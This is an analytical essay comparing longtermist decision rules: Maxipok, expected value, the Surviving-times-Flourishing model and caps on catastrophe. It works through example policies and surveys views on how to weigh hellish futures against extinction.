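Maxipok can go wrong if lasting changes of moderate size are possible. The paper's example is Strong World Government, which prevents bioterrorism but imposes permanent authoritarian control. It removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the value of every surviving future by 5%, so expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok still recommends the government, because losing 5% of the future's value is far from an existential catastrophe. In general, a policy that removes an extinction risk of *r* and reduces the value of every surviving future by a fraction *d* increases expected value only if *d* is smaller than *r*. If the terrorists had posed a 10% risk, the government would have been the better choice. Maxipok recommends it in both cases, and would still do so if the permanent loss were 40%.

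Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose to argue against a particularly strong form of Maxipok, which pushed them to choose an equally strong form of Dichotomy. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, he says that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. We should ask how often it gives good answers, especially compared with other rules people might realistically use, and one counterexample can't establish that.

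He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy much more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. A loss of over 90% counts as an existential catastrophe even under the stricter of Greaves's two thresholds. If he is right, Maxipok already covers most of the lasting changes that matter, and Strong World Government is an exception. But he offers this as an intuition, and MacAskill and Assadi's examples of divided resources suggest that exceptions might be common.

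Cotton-Barratt also says that before giving up Maxipok he would want practical guidance for finding better options, not just proof that they exist. This is a fair complaint. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions alter the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Deciding whether an event qualifies requires estimating expected value, which a rule of thumb is meant to avoid.

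Maximising the chance of a near-best future has the opposite blind spot. It gives no credit for anything below its line, so it treats a mostly great future, an empty planet and a hell as equally good. Each rule would approve a terrible change to policy C:

| Version of policy C | Hellish | Empty | Mediocre | Mostly great | Near-best | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 18% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
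| Change that Maxipok approves | 2% | 17% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Change that the near-best rule approves | 71% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 11% | −0.60 |

In the second row, the chance of catastrophe falls by one percentage point, but every surviving future becomes mediocre. In the third row, the chance of a near-best future rises by one point, but every mediocre or mostly great future becomes either near-best or hellish. No real policy is likely to be this extreme. Still, the near-best rule is the more dangerous of the two to follow literally, because it ignores how many of the failures are hellish, while Maxipok at least aims to avoid hellish futures.

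### When one probability is the right tool

The probability of extinction is enough to compare two policies when they differ in nothing else that matters. If both would lead to the same mix of futures given survival, and that mix is good on average, the policy with the lower chance of extinction has the higher expected value. Tracking and deflecting asteroids comes close to meeting this condition, because it probably has little effect on what kind of civilisation survives. A world government with powers of surveillance and control could have a large effect on that.

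Asteroid risk is also unusually easy to measure. Bostrom reported an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and astronomers can count the ones they have found. Nobody has comparable data on near-best futures, or could easily tell whether one had arrived. Comparable data is also missing for most of the larger existential risks, so Maxipok has less of an advantage in measurability than the asteroid case suggests.

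A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. With AI, for example, we may not know whether it is safer to slow development down or to press on in the hope of solving alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Switching to expected value doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone who can't tell which approach is safer will probably also struggle to tell which has the higher expected value.

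Maxipok may be most useful for reaching agreement. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. People who disagree about whether the best future contains mostly bliss or mostly friendship can still work together to prevent a future with neither.

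This agreement weakens as the definition of catastrophe broadens. Most people would call a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe, but the dictator's supporters would not, and many people would deny that a mediocre future is one. Governments that want a shared target would therefore do best to agree to reduce the probability of a specific danger, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. They would still have to check how each proposed safeguard affects the futures in which it works.

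## Combining both ends of the distribution

Expected value accounts for the whole range of outcomes, but a single total doesn't show why one policy is better than another. In the example, C's expected value is 0.195 higher than A's, and someone given only that number can't tell whether C is safer or leads to better societies.

### Splitting the gain

*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula that separates the two. Let P be the probability that an action avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. Compare an action x with a baseline b, which for MacAskill and Assadi means wasting whatever time or money one controls. If every catastrophe is worth 0, the gain from x is:

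(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term, the *existential impact*, is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival would have been worth anyway. The second, the *trajectory impact*, is the improvement in the futures where civilisation survives, multiplied by the chance that it survives.

Option A, the baseline, has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its surviving futures are worth 0.233 on average. Option C has an 80% chance, and its surviving futures are worth 0.525 on average. The extra catastrophes under C lower expected value by 0.10 × 0.233, or 0.023, while the better surviving futures raise it by 0.80 × 0.292, or 0.233. The chance of a hellish future is also 1.5 percentage points higher under C, which reduces expected value by another 0.015 because such a future is worth −1 rather than 0.

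| Comparison | Chance of catastrophe | Surviving futures | Hellish futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C instead of A | −0.023 | +0.233 | −0.015 | +0.195 |
| B instead of A | −0.047 | +0.207 | −0.045 | +0.115 |
| C instead of B | +0.053 | −0.003 | +0.030 | +0.080 |

C beats A because it leads to much better societies, despite being more dangerous. It beats B because it is safer, although the surviving futures under B are slightly better on average (0.529, against 0.525 under C).

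The size of each part depends partly on a convention. The formula values lost survival at the baseline's K. If we valued it at C's K instead, the extra catastrophes would subtract 0.053 and the better futures would add 0.263. The total is the same either way, and for small changes the two methods nearly agree. When the options differ as much as A and C do, anyone who claims that "most of the gain comes from X" should state which method they used.

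### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought uses a close relative of this split to decide what altruists should work on. In its *SF model*, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F, where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Ignore everything before 2100, on the longtermist assumption that the best action must be near-best for what comes later.
2. Drop the futures in which something this century guarantees a value close to zero, since they add almost nothing to the total.
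3. Drop the futures in which civilisation gets through this century but not through a much longer period, say the next billion years. They are too short to matter much by comparison.
4. Assume that nobody can change the chance of surviving that longer period, and that the chance is the same whatever we do. It then multiplies every option by the same number, so we can leave it out without changing the ranking.

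The remaining quantity is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the expected value of a future that survives both periods. Forethought also assumes that F is positive, because if F were negative, raising S would make things worse.

In the discussion of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a commenter objected to the fourth step because getting through one century isn't enough. The commenter argued that longtermists should care about *existential security*, a lasting reduction of existential risk to a very low level. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of work on Surviving and on Flourishing equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. He added that efforts to reduce that later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on Flourishing. Another commenter gave a good counterexample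 to this last point. If five settlements on different planets each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in some period, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000, even if human decisions became no wiser.

Hellish futures are far from zero, so in this model they reduce F and leave S alone. That gives the three policies these scores:

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
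| Policy A | 0.905 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Policy B | 0.75 | 0.427 | 0.32 |
| Policy C | 0.82 | 0.488 | 0.40 |

A has the highest S, but C has the highest product. Forethought argues more generally that when two quantities aren't perfectly correlated and there are many options, the option with the highest product rarely scores highest on either quantity. So someone who maximizes S is very unlikely to have found the best option.

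The product works only because F is an expected value. An earlier forum post, *Good v. Optimal Futures*, instead multiplies two probabilities: the chance of reaching existential security, and the chance of the best trajectory given that we reach it. The post considers three trajectories, and the best, a galaxy filled with simulated minds, is so much more valuable than the other two that they can be ignored. When the other trajectories can't be ignored, the method fails, because the chance of surviving times the chance of a near-best future given survival is just the chance of a near-best future. The method therefore accounts for only the top end of the distribution and would choose policy B.

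### Where there is more to gain

Forethought argues that Flourishing is the bigger problem because we are further from its maximum. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would raise S by 20 percentage points, and because a surviving future is worth 0.1, this would add 0.02 in expected value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.9 to the value of each, and with an 80% chance of survival this would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

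There are two ways to compare smaller improvements. One is to raise either S or F by one percentage point. Raising F then gains S/F times as much as raising S. The other is to close 1% of the gap between either one and 100%, which makes the ratio S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. Forethought prefers the second.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for one-point gains | Ratio for proportional gains |
|---|---|---|---|
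| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

(In the last row of its own table of proportional gains, Forethought gives the two gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801. Both are 100 times too large. They should be 0.000001 and 0.009801, but the ratio of 9,801 is right.)

Allowing for its uncertainty about both numbers, Forethought puts the scale of the Flourishing problem at about 100 times that of the Surviving problem.

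The difference between 19 and 361 in the third row comes entirely from the choice of unit. At 95% survival, 1% of the shortfall in S is only a twentieth of a percentage point, while 1% of the shortfall in F is nearly a whole point. Neither ratio measures how much good a given amount of money would do, which also depends on how hard it is to achieve a unit of progress on each problem, measured in the same units.

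Both ratios are above 1 exactly when S is higher than F. MacAskill warns that his argument doesn't work for people who think catastrophe is very likely, but with F at 10% they would have to put its probability above 90% before Surviving became the bigger problem. One commenter read him as claiming that survival was nearly assured, and another replied that he seemed to mean only that we are closer to the top on S than on F. The argument is more vulnerable to an easygoing moral view. Someone who puts F at 90% and S at 80% should think there is more to gain from survival, even though their chance of catastrophe is the same as MacAskill's.

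### How likely survival is

MacAskill cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction this century: about 4% from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions. He also cites Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe of all kinds. Only Ord's estimate covers the full range of outcomes that S excludes, which includes permanent disempowerment and other near-worthless futures in which people survive, as well as extinction.

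Estimates for AI alone cover a much wider range. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question, asked of people about to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Because these people chose to attend, their answers are weak evidence of what informed people in general believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals, from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by "doom".

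These figures don't translate exactly into S, partly because the question to the AI researchers set no deadline, but they show how much the argument depends on which estimate is used. If F is 10% and AI is the only danger, the ratio for proportional gains is about 171 using the researchers' median, 47 using their mean, and 9 using the Harvard audience's mean, so flourishing remains the larger problem in all three cases.

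Expertise doesn't settle which estimate to use. A commenter who works on AI alignment argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem, and that a risk below 10% isn't credible. Another replied that pessimists are more likely to enter the field and stay in it, and that people who reject the arguments have little reason to publicise their views.

### Which worlds get saved

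Multiplying S by F can also overstate the value of an increase in S. Each extra point of survival may be worth less than F, because the worlds that need saving may be worse than average.

Philip Trammell made this point in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Suppose we don't know whether humans will become steadily more peaceful or remain prone to terrible wars. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, so preventing the impact saves an average world. Preventing a nuclear war mostly saves war-prone worlds, whose futures may be less valuable.

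In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened had we not prevented it, the probability that the world is badly run rises to (0.5 × 0.38) / 0.20, or 95%. Expected Flourishing then falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Forethought concludes that raising S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be.

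The discount should be slightly larger, because F in the SF model is the value of the future *given survival*, and well-run worlds are more likely to survive. Accounting for this raises the starting value of F from 10% to about 12%, so saving a world is worth less than a sixth of the naive figure.

How far this discount applies to real interventions depends on what causes the risk. It is steep in the example because the badly run world has 19 times the risk of the well-run one. An asteroid threatens both equally, so the worlds saved from it would be of average value. Forethought also mentions a factor that works against the discount. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, the risk of an AI takeover is higher, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with its computers.

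A commenter on MacAskill's post thought competition was a bigger counterexample. Rivalry between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so the worlds in most danger might have unusually good prospects. MacAskill found it unclear whether the historical benefits of competition would carry over to the far future. Another commenter said their estimate of the risk depended mainly on how hard alignment is, which seems to have little to do with how well society is run. MacAskill answered that the relevant worlds are those where the problem was solvable but nobody else would have solved it, and that such a world is probably in poor shape. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it supports a discount of unknown size, not a factor of five. Forethought calls the question debatable.

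### Whether anyone can raise Flourishing

A large shortfall in Flourishing is a reason to work on it only if the work can succeed. Forethought says that if its case for working on Flourishing fails, it is probably because the work can't achieve enough. With S at 95% and F at 5%, one extra point of S is worth a nineteenth of a point of F. If the same effort could add either a full point of S or a fiftieth of a point of F, it should go to S.

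There are several reasons to expect Flourishing to be harder to improve:

- Most people badly want to survive, and few care whether a distant civilisation makes subtle moral mistakes. Some would oppose the work, for instance if giving AI systems welfare rights went against their own interests.
- One company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. Rules on AI rights or the ownership of space need agreement from many governments.
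- Some of the questions will arise only after AI has become much more capable. By then AI systems may do most of the work on them, and what people do now may turn out to be irrelevant.
- New fields take years to produce results, so the work looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

The first of these reasons is also Forethought's main evidence that Flourishing is neglected. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for improving the far future, so fewer people work on it, but its advocates also have less support to draw on.

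More hopefully, Forethought argues that problems rarely differ enormously in difficulty. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem, then a problem ten times harder needs about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Few problems that look approachable at all are that much harder. Forethought gives more weight to history. Ten years before it wrote, there seemed to be little anyone could usefully do about AI takeover or engineered pathogens, but research and new organisations changed that. These examples are encouraging but selective, since fields that stayed intractable are less likely to come to mind.

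Forethought roughly guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors about cancel out. Combined with the hundredfold difference in scale, these guesses would make work on Flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable. But Forethought concludes only that the two are "in the same ballpark". This weaker conclusion is more sensible, because the tractability figure is the least certain of the three and nobody has tested it. MacAskill gives tractability as his reason for not ranking Flourishing higher.

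Scale, neglectedness and tractability help people decide where to look for good policies, before they have forecasts to compare. They don't bear directly on the choice between A, B and C, because the forecasts for each policy already include how well it would work.

### A cap on catastrophe

Estimating K or F requires assigning a value to every kind of surviving future. Someone who wants to avoid that could try to combine the two simple probabilities instead. For example, they could set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, then choose the policy within that limit that has the highest chance of a near-best future.

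| Cap | Policies allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | A | A |
| 20% | A and C | C |
| 30% | A, B and C | B |

Whoever sets the cap chooses the policy, and each cap implies a judgement about how much danger a better chance of the best future is worth. A 15% cap implies that the five extra percentage points of near-best probability under C don't justify ten more points of catastrophe probability. A 20% cap implies that they do, but that a further 15 points of near-best probability under B don't justify another ten points of catastrophe probability. Someone who uses the 20% cap therefore accepts a poor trade and refuses a much better one. A 30% cap implies that both trades are acceptable.

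The 20% cap selects the policy with the highest expected value, but only by luck. If all of C's mostly-great futures became mediocre, its expected value would fall from 0.40 to 0.15, below A's 0.205. The rule would still select C, because neither of the two probabilities would have changed.

Thresholds can also hide a loss at the top of the scale. The strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the value of every future by 5%. If the undiminished future counts as the best feasible one, a future worth 95% as much is still near-best. The government then guarantees a near-best future with no risk of catastrophe, so it wins under any cap on that risk, even though its expected value is lower.

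A cap makes more sense as a limit on what people may do to each other than as a measure of how good a prospect is. A government might reasonably refuse to expose its citizens to more than a certain risk of death, whatever the benefit to people in a million years. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. Someone who sets a cap for that reason should say so, and should still use expected value, or another measure they prefer, to compare the policies the cap allows.

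### A weighted difference

The other simple combination has no sharp limit. Take the chance of a near-best future and subtract the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by a weight w. The scores in percentage points are:

- Policy A: 5 − 10w
- Policy B: 25 − 30w
- Policy C: 10 − 20w

B ranks first if w is below 1, and A ranks first if w is above 1. At exactly 1, A and B both score −5 and C scores −10. C beats A only if w is below 0.5 and beats B only if w is above 1.5, so no weight can put it first.

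A coin toss between A and B shows why. It has the same 20% chance of catastrophe as C and a higher chance of a near-best future, 15% against 10%. Anyone who looks only at those two numbers has to prefer the coin toss, even though its expected value is 0.26 and C's is 0.40. The coin toss would also replace C as the best option under the 20% cap if people were allowed to choose policies at random.

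The weight contains a precise assumption about the futures that the rule seems to ignore. Give catastrophes the value 0, near-best futures the value 1, and everything in between a single value m. Ranking policies by expected value is then the same as using the weighted difference with:

w = m / (1 − m)

A weight of 1 means that every intermediate future is worth 0.5, a weight of 3 means 0.75, and a weight of one ninth means 0.1. Someone may say out of caution that avoiding a catastrophe matters three times as much as gaining a near-best future, but this also implies that a mediocre civilisation is worth three quarters of the best feasible one.

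In the example, the intermediate futures are worth either 0.1 or 0.6, and C's strength is that it has many worth 0.6. A single m can't represent that. One could repair the rule by adding separately weighted terms for the chance of a mostly great future and the chance of a hellish one. But with a suitable weight for each class of future, the weighted difference becomes expected value, which requires assigning all the values the rule was meant to avoid.

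## Weighing futures worse than extinction

Policy C has a 2% chance of a hellish future and an 18% chance of an empty one, for a 20% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a change to the policy swapped the first two figures. The policy would then be nine times as likely to end in vast suffering, but someone who gives every catastrophe the value 0 would rate both versions equally, because the chance of catastrophe would still be 20% and the chance of a near-best future would still be 10%.

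If a hellish future has a value of −1, the swap lowers C's expected value from 0.40 to 0.24. But −1 was chosen for convenience. If the true value is −10, the swap lowers C's expected value from 0.22 to −1.38. From here on, −k stands for the value of a hellish future. Much of the disagreement about the long-run future is about how large k is.

### How vast suffering could come about

*Risks of astronomical suffering*, or *s-risks*, are risks of events that would create suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. A future with that much suffering isn't necessarily hellish overall. If 99% of the people in an enormous civilisation flourished and 1% lived in agony, the amount of agony could be astronomical, but many people would still think the civilisation better than an empty universe.

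A future could be worse than extinction even if no one intended harm. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out that people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, and the harm to animals was a side effect. Future societies might similarly create digital minds for work, experiments or entertainment without caring how those minds feel. These minds might be able to suffer, and they could greatly outnumber the beings in charge. Deliberately creating minds that suffer as much as possible would produce far more suffering from the same resources, but fewer people would want to do it.

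### Four views of suffering

*Symmetric totalism* is the version of the total view that treats a unit of suffering as exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good. Many people feel that the worst agony outweighs the greatest joy, but evolution may explain this feeling. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that an animal can be killed in a few minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Natural selection therefore gave humans a capacity for terrible pain without an equal capacity for joy. Beings designed differently might have equal capacities for both. The main objection to symmetric totalism is that it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On this conclusion, for any world of wonderfully happy people, there is a better world that contains billions of tortured people and enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

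A *moderate suffering-focused view* gives suffering extra weight, so that one unit of it might cancel ten units of happiness. This fits the common intuition that preventing suffering matters more the worse the suffering gets, and still allows a good life to contain some pain. But it's hard to say why the weight should be ten rather than three or a hundred. And no finite weight avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. With a weight of ten, enough barely good lives can still outweigh terrible suffering, though it takes about ten times as many.

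On a *lexical threshold view*, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness for others can make up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. There is some number of tortured lives that would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. Adding happy people to the world makes it worse if enough people with lives not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

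He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. On these assumptions, if one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones, then ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten million slightly bad ones, and so on for any number. That contradicts the first premise, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs any given population of happy people. One tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs the happy population.

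Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. Someone could reject the second premise by holding that certain lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Denying that all populations are comparable helps less, because a weaker conclusion still follows, that some larger number of tortured lives would outweigh all happiness.

Defenders of the threshold view sometimes appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks they do so because the city wrongs the child, not because her suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. He imagines a variation in which the child lives in a distant country and isn't the source of the city's happiness, but rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. His reaction to this case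 is different.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, appeals to a more direct intuition. Many people would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness followed, and they believe a perfectly rational, self-interested person would refuse too. The critique argues that we should trust this intuition unless there is a compelling argument that enough happiness can make up for any harm. The intuition is some evidence for a threshold, but nobody can properly imagine either the torture or an unlimited reward.

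The forum essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism* raises what it calls the sequencing objection. A standard version starts with a horrific torture and replaces it with a much larger number of slightly milder tortures, which seems worse. Repeating this step many times leads to an enormous number of mild pains, which enough happiness could surely outweigh. If each step makes things worse, enough happiness could also outweigh the original torture. A defender of the threshold must say that at some step a tiny reduction in intensity matters more than any increase in numbers. The view also has trouble with risk. If any increase in the probability of a tortured life outweighs all happiness, a policy with a 0.5000001% chance of such a life is worse than one with a 0.5% chance, however good its other outcomes are.

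*Negative utilitarianism* gives suffering absolute priority. *Against negative utilitarianism* (Gustafsson 2022) defines it as the view that we ought to minimise total pain. The best argument for it is that pain is bad for the person while they feel it, and another person's joy does nothing to relieve it, whereas the absence of a happy person doesn't hurt anyone. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". But on this view it would be wrong to allow a single pinprick for the sake of any amount of happiness, and the best outcome would be the immediate end of all sentient life. Many philosophers think the second implication refutes the view.

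Gustafsson grants that many of the usual counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have equivalents for classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus pain. Classical utilitarianism would also favour killing everyone, for instance, if happier beings would take their place. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* argues that the counterexamples to classical utilitarianism are worse. This matters when choosing between the two theories, but it gives no reason to prefer either to a view that avoids both sets of counterexamples.

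The threshold view also seems to favour extinction, since somebody in the future will almost certainly fall below the threshold. Mogensen replies that the threshold could be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever fall below it. Mogensen also argues that a ranking of populations doesn't determine what we should do, because we may have other strong reasons to preserve humanity.

### Common-sense Infernotopia

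Someone can reach a similar conclusion without giving suffering any special weight. The solar system full of beings in agony, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls *Common-sense Infernotopia*, seems to get worse in proportion to its size, while common-sense utopia doesn't seem to get proportionally better as it grows.

Suppose Common-sense utopia, around one star, is worth 1 unit and is already close to the upper limit of value. The best possible future is then also worth about 1 unit. But if badness grows in proportion to size, a future that fills all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with misery is worth about −10²² units. The expected value of survival is therefore negative if the chance of that future is greater than about 1 in 10²². Nobody can predict billions of years confidently enough to put the chance below that, which is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row.

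Someone who wants to avoid this result could question one of the assumptions:

- **Goodness may keep growing too.** The best future is then also about 10²² times better than Common-sense utopia, and the sign of the total depends on how likely the two extremes are. The cost is having to accept a linear view, with the gambles that many people find fanatical.
- **Badness may have a limit.** Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. If a world were already close to the limit, adding a vast amount of further suffering would barely make it worse, and a little extra happiness could justify it.
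- **Badness may grow more slowly than size.** It would have to grow much more slowly. If it grew only with the square root of size, the worst future would still be 10¹¹ times as bad as one Infernotopia, and a chance of 1 in 100 billion would be enough to make survival a bad prospect.
- **Tiny probabilities may deserve less weight** than expected value gives them, which is a question about attitudes to risk.

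The first option seems the easiest to accept. The intuition that a bigger utopia is hardly better is no more reliable than other intuitions about enormous numbers, and the argument works only if that intuition is almost exactly right. If value keeps growing even slowly with size, the best future is worth far more than 1 unit, and the critical probability rises accordingly.

### Whether survival is good on balance

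Brauner and Grosse-Holz first estimated the value of humanity's future by extrapolating from the present. They judge that most human lives are worth living, that most farmed animals' lives are not, and that wild animals' lives may well be bad on average. In their model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space, the expected value is positive if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Using the square root gives small wild animals far more influence, because an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human then counts for a hundredth as much as a human instead of a ten-thousandth. Extrapolation doesn't tell us much, because nobody knows which method is right.

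Their stronger argument is that future people might want the same things we would want on reflection, or things we would regard as neutral. They are unlikely to want exactly the opposite, because there are so many other things to want. If they have powerful technology, they will therefore use more resources to create what we value than to create what we think is bad. MacAskill and Assadi agree that far fewer people would try to maximise the bad than the good.

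Indifferent people can still cause enormous suffering as a side effect, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept. On some views, agony alone is enough to make a life terrible, while a really valuable life needs friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure. If so, a society that aimed at neither kind of life could create terrible ones much more easily than very valuable ones.

Our descendants could decide not to settle space if the evidence suggests that doing so would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little, because the worst futures will mostly be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use it. In their model, the option was worth only 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9.

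They put more weight on the possibility that others would settle space in our place, because the others would probably share fewer of our values. This can give even pessimists a reason to want humanity to survive. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −1, thinks there is a probability p that others would replace us, and expects them to be x times as bad. Extinction is then worth −px, so survival is better only if px is greater than 1. If p is 50%, the others would have to be more than twice as bad as us. We have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with, so any estimate of x is largely a guess.

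Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most welfarist views, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that focus fairly strongly on suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* came from a team that had agreed in advance to argue the other side but was still divided. One author made the strongest case they could for extinction, then concluded that survival is probably good, because the extreme futures contain most of the value and they found it hard to imagine advanced AI deliberately optimising for bad outcomes.

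That argument settles whether survival is good or bad only for some values of k. If only the best and hellish futures mattered, survival would be good when the best future was more than k times as likely as the hellish one. So two people can agree that the best future is ten times as likely as the hellish one and still disagree about survival, because one has a k of 2 and the other a k of 50. People with the same k can also disagree if their forecasts differ. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, hasn't found strong arguments for any particular forecast and suspects that these forecasts rely heavily on intuition.

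Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely. But someone who decides that survival has negative expected value shouldn't conclude that they may try to end humanity. The attempt would violate the rights of everyone alive and, if it failed, could leave a more violent world. They can instead work to make hellish futures less likely, which people who favour survival also want.

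### Choosing k

The expected values of the three policies are:

- Policy A: 0.21 − 0.005k
- Policy B: 0.37 − 0.05k
- Policy C: 0.42 − 0.02k

Suppose a gamble leads to either a hellish future or a best feasible future. The last column of the table below gives the chance of the hellish future that would make the gamble exactly as good as extinction.

| k | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice | Chance of hell equal to extinction |
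|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 | C | 50% |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.12 | 0.32 | C | 16.7% |
| 14 | 0.14 | −0.33 | 0.14 | A or C | 6.7% |
| 21 | 0.105 | −0.68 | 0 | A | 4.5% |
| 42 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.42 | A | 2.3% |

C ranks highest until k reaches 14, and A ranks highest after that. B ranks below A once k passes about 3.6. All three become worse than certain extinction as k rises, B at 7.4, C at 21 and A at 42.

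To find their own k, a person can ask what chance of a hellish future, q, would make that gamble exactly as good as painless extinction. At that point:

k = (1 − q) / q

Someone who answers 10% has a k of 9 and should choose C, while someone who answers 5% has a k of 19 and should choose A. Since a small difference between two very uncertain answers can change the policy, it helps to check them with a second question. This one replaces the best feasible future in the gamble with a mostly great one, worth 0.6. A person with a k of 14 should then answer about 4%. If they say 10%, at least one of their answers or scores needs revising.

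High and low values of k both have uncomfortable implications. If k is 1, a coin toss between the best feasible future and a hellish one is no worse than painless extinction. If k is 50, extinction is better than policy A, even though A has a 99.5% chance of avoiding a hellish future. On a lexical threshold view, no finite k is high enough to reflect how bad a hellish future would be.

A symmetric view doesn't imply a k of 1 either, because k also depends on the size of the hellish future. If value is proportional to resources, a hell confined to one solar system is tiny compared with a best feasible future that spans billions of galaxies, so its k is close to 0.

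A single k for all hellish futures can be misleading because a few extreme cases can dominate the average. On a view that sets an upper limit on value but no lower limit, Moorhouse and MacAskill use −10,000 as an illustrative value for the worst feasible future. If one hellish future in a thousand were that bad and the others were worth −1, the average would be about −11. Someone who pictured a typical hellish future would then choose a k about one-eleventh as large as it should be. It's better to ask about moderate and extreme cases separately, then weight each answer by the probability of that case.

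### A separate limit on hellish futures

People who can't settle on a k could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of a hellish future. They could then choose the policy with the highest expected value among those within that limit, scoring hellish futures as 0.

| Maximum chance of a hellish future | Policies allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | A |
| 2% | A and C | C |
| 5% | A, B and C | C |

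A cap on the probability of hell distinguishes extinction from torture, which a cap on all catastrophes does not. It also lets people with very different views of suffering agree on a limit without agreeing on k, the number for how bad hell is. But rejecting C because of a 1% limit still makes sense only if k is at least 14, because it means giving up 0.21 in expected value from the other futures to make hell 1.5 percentage points less likely.

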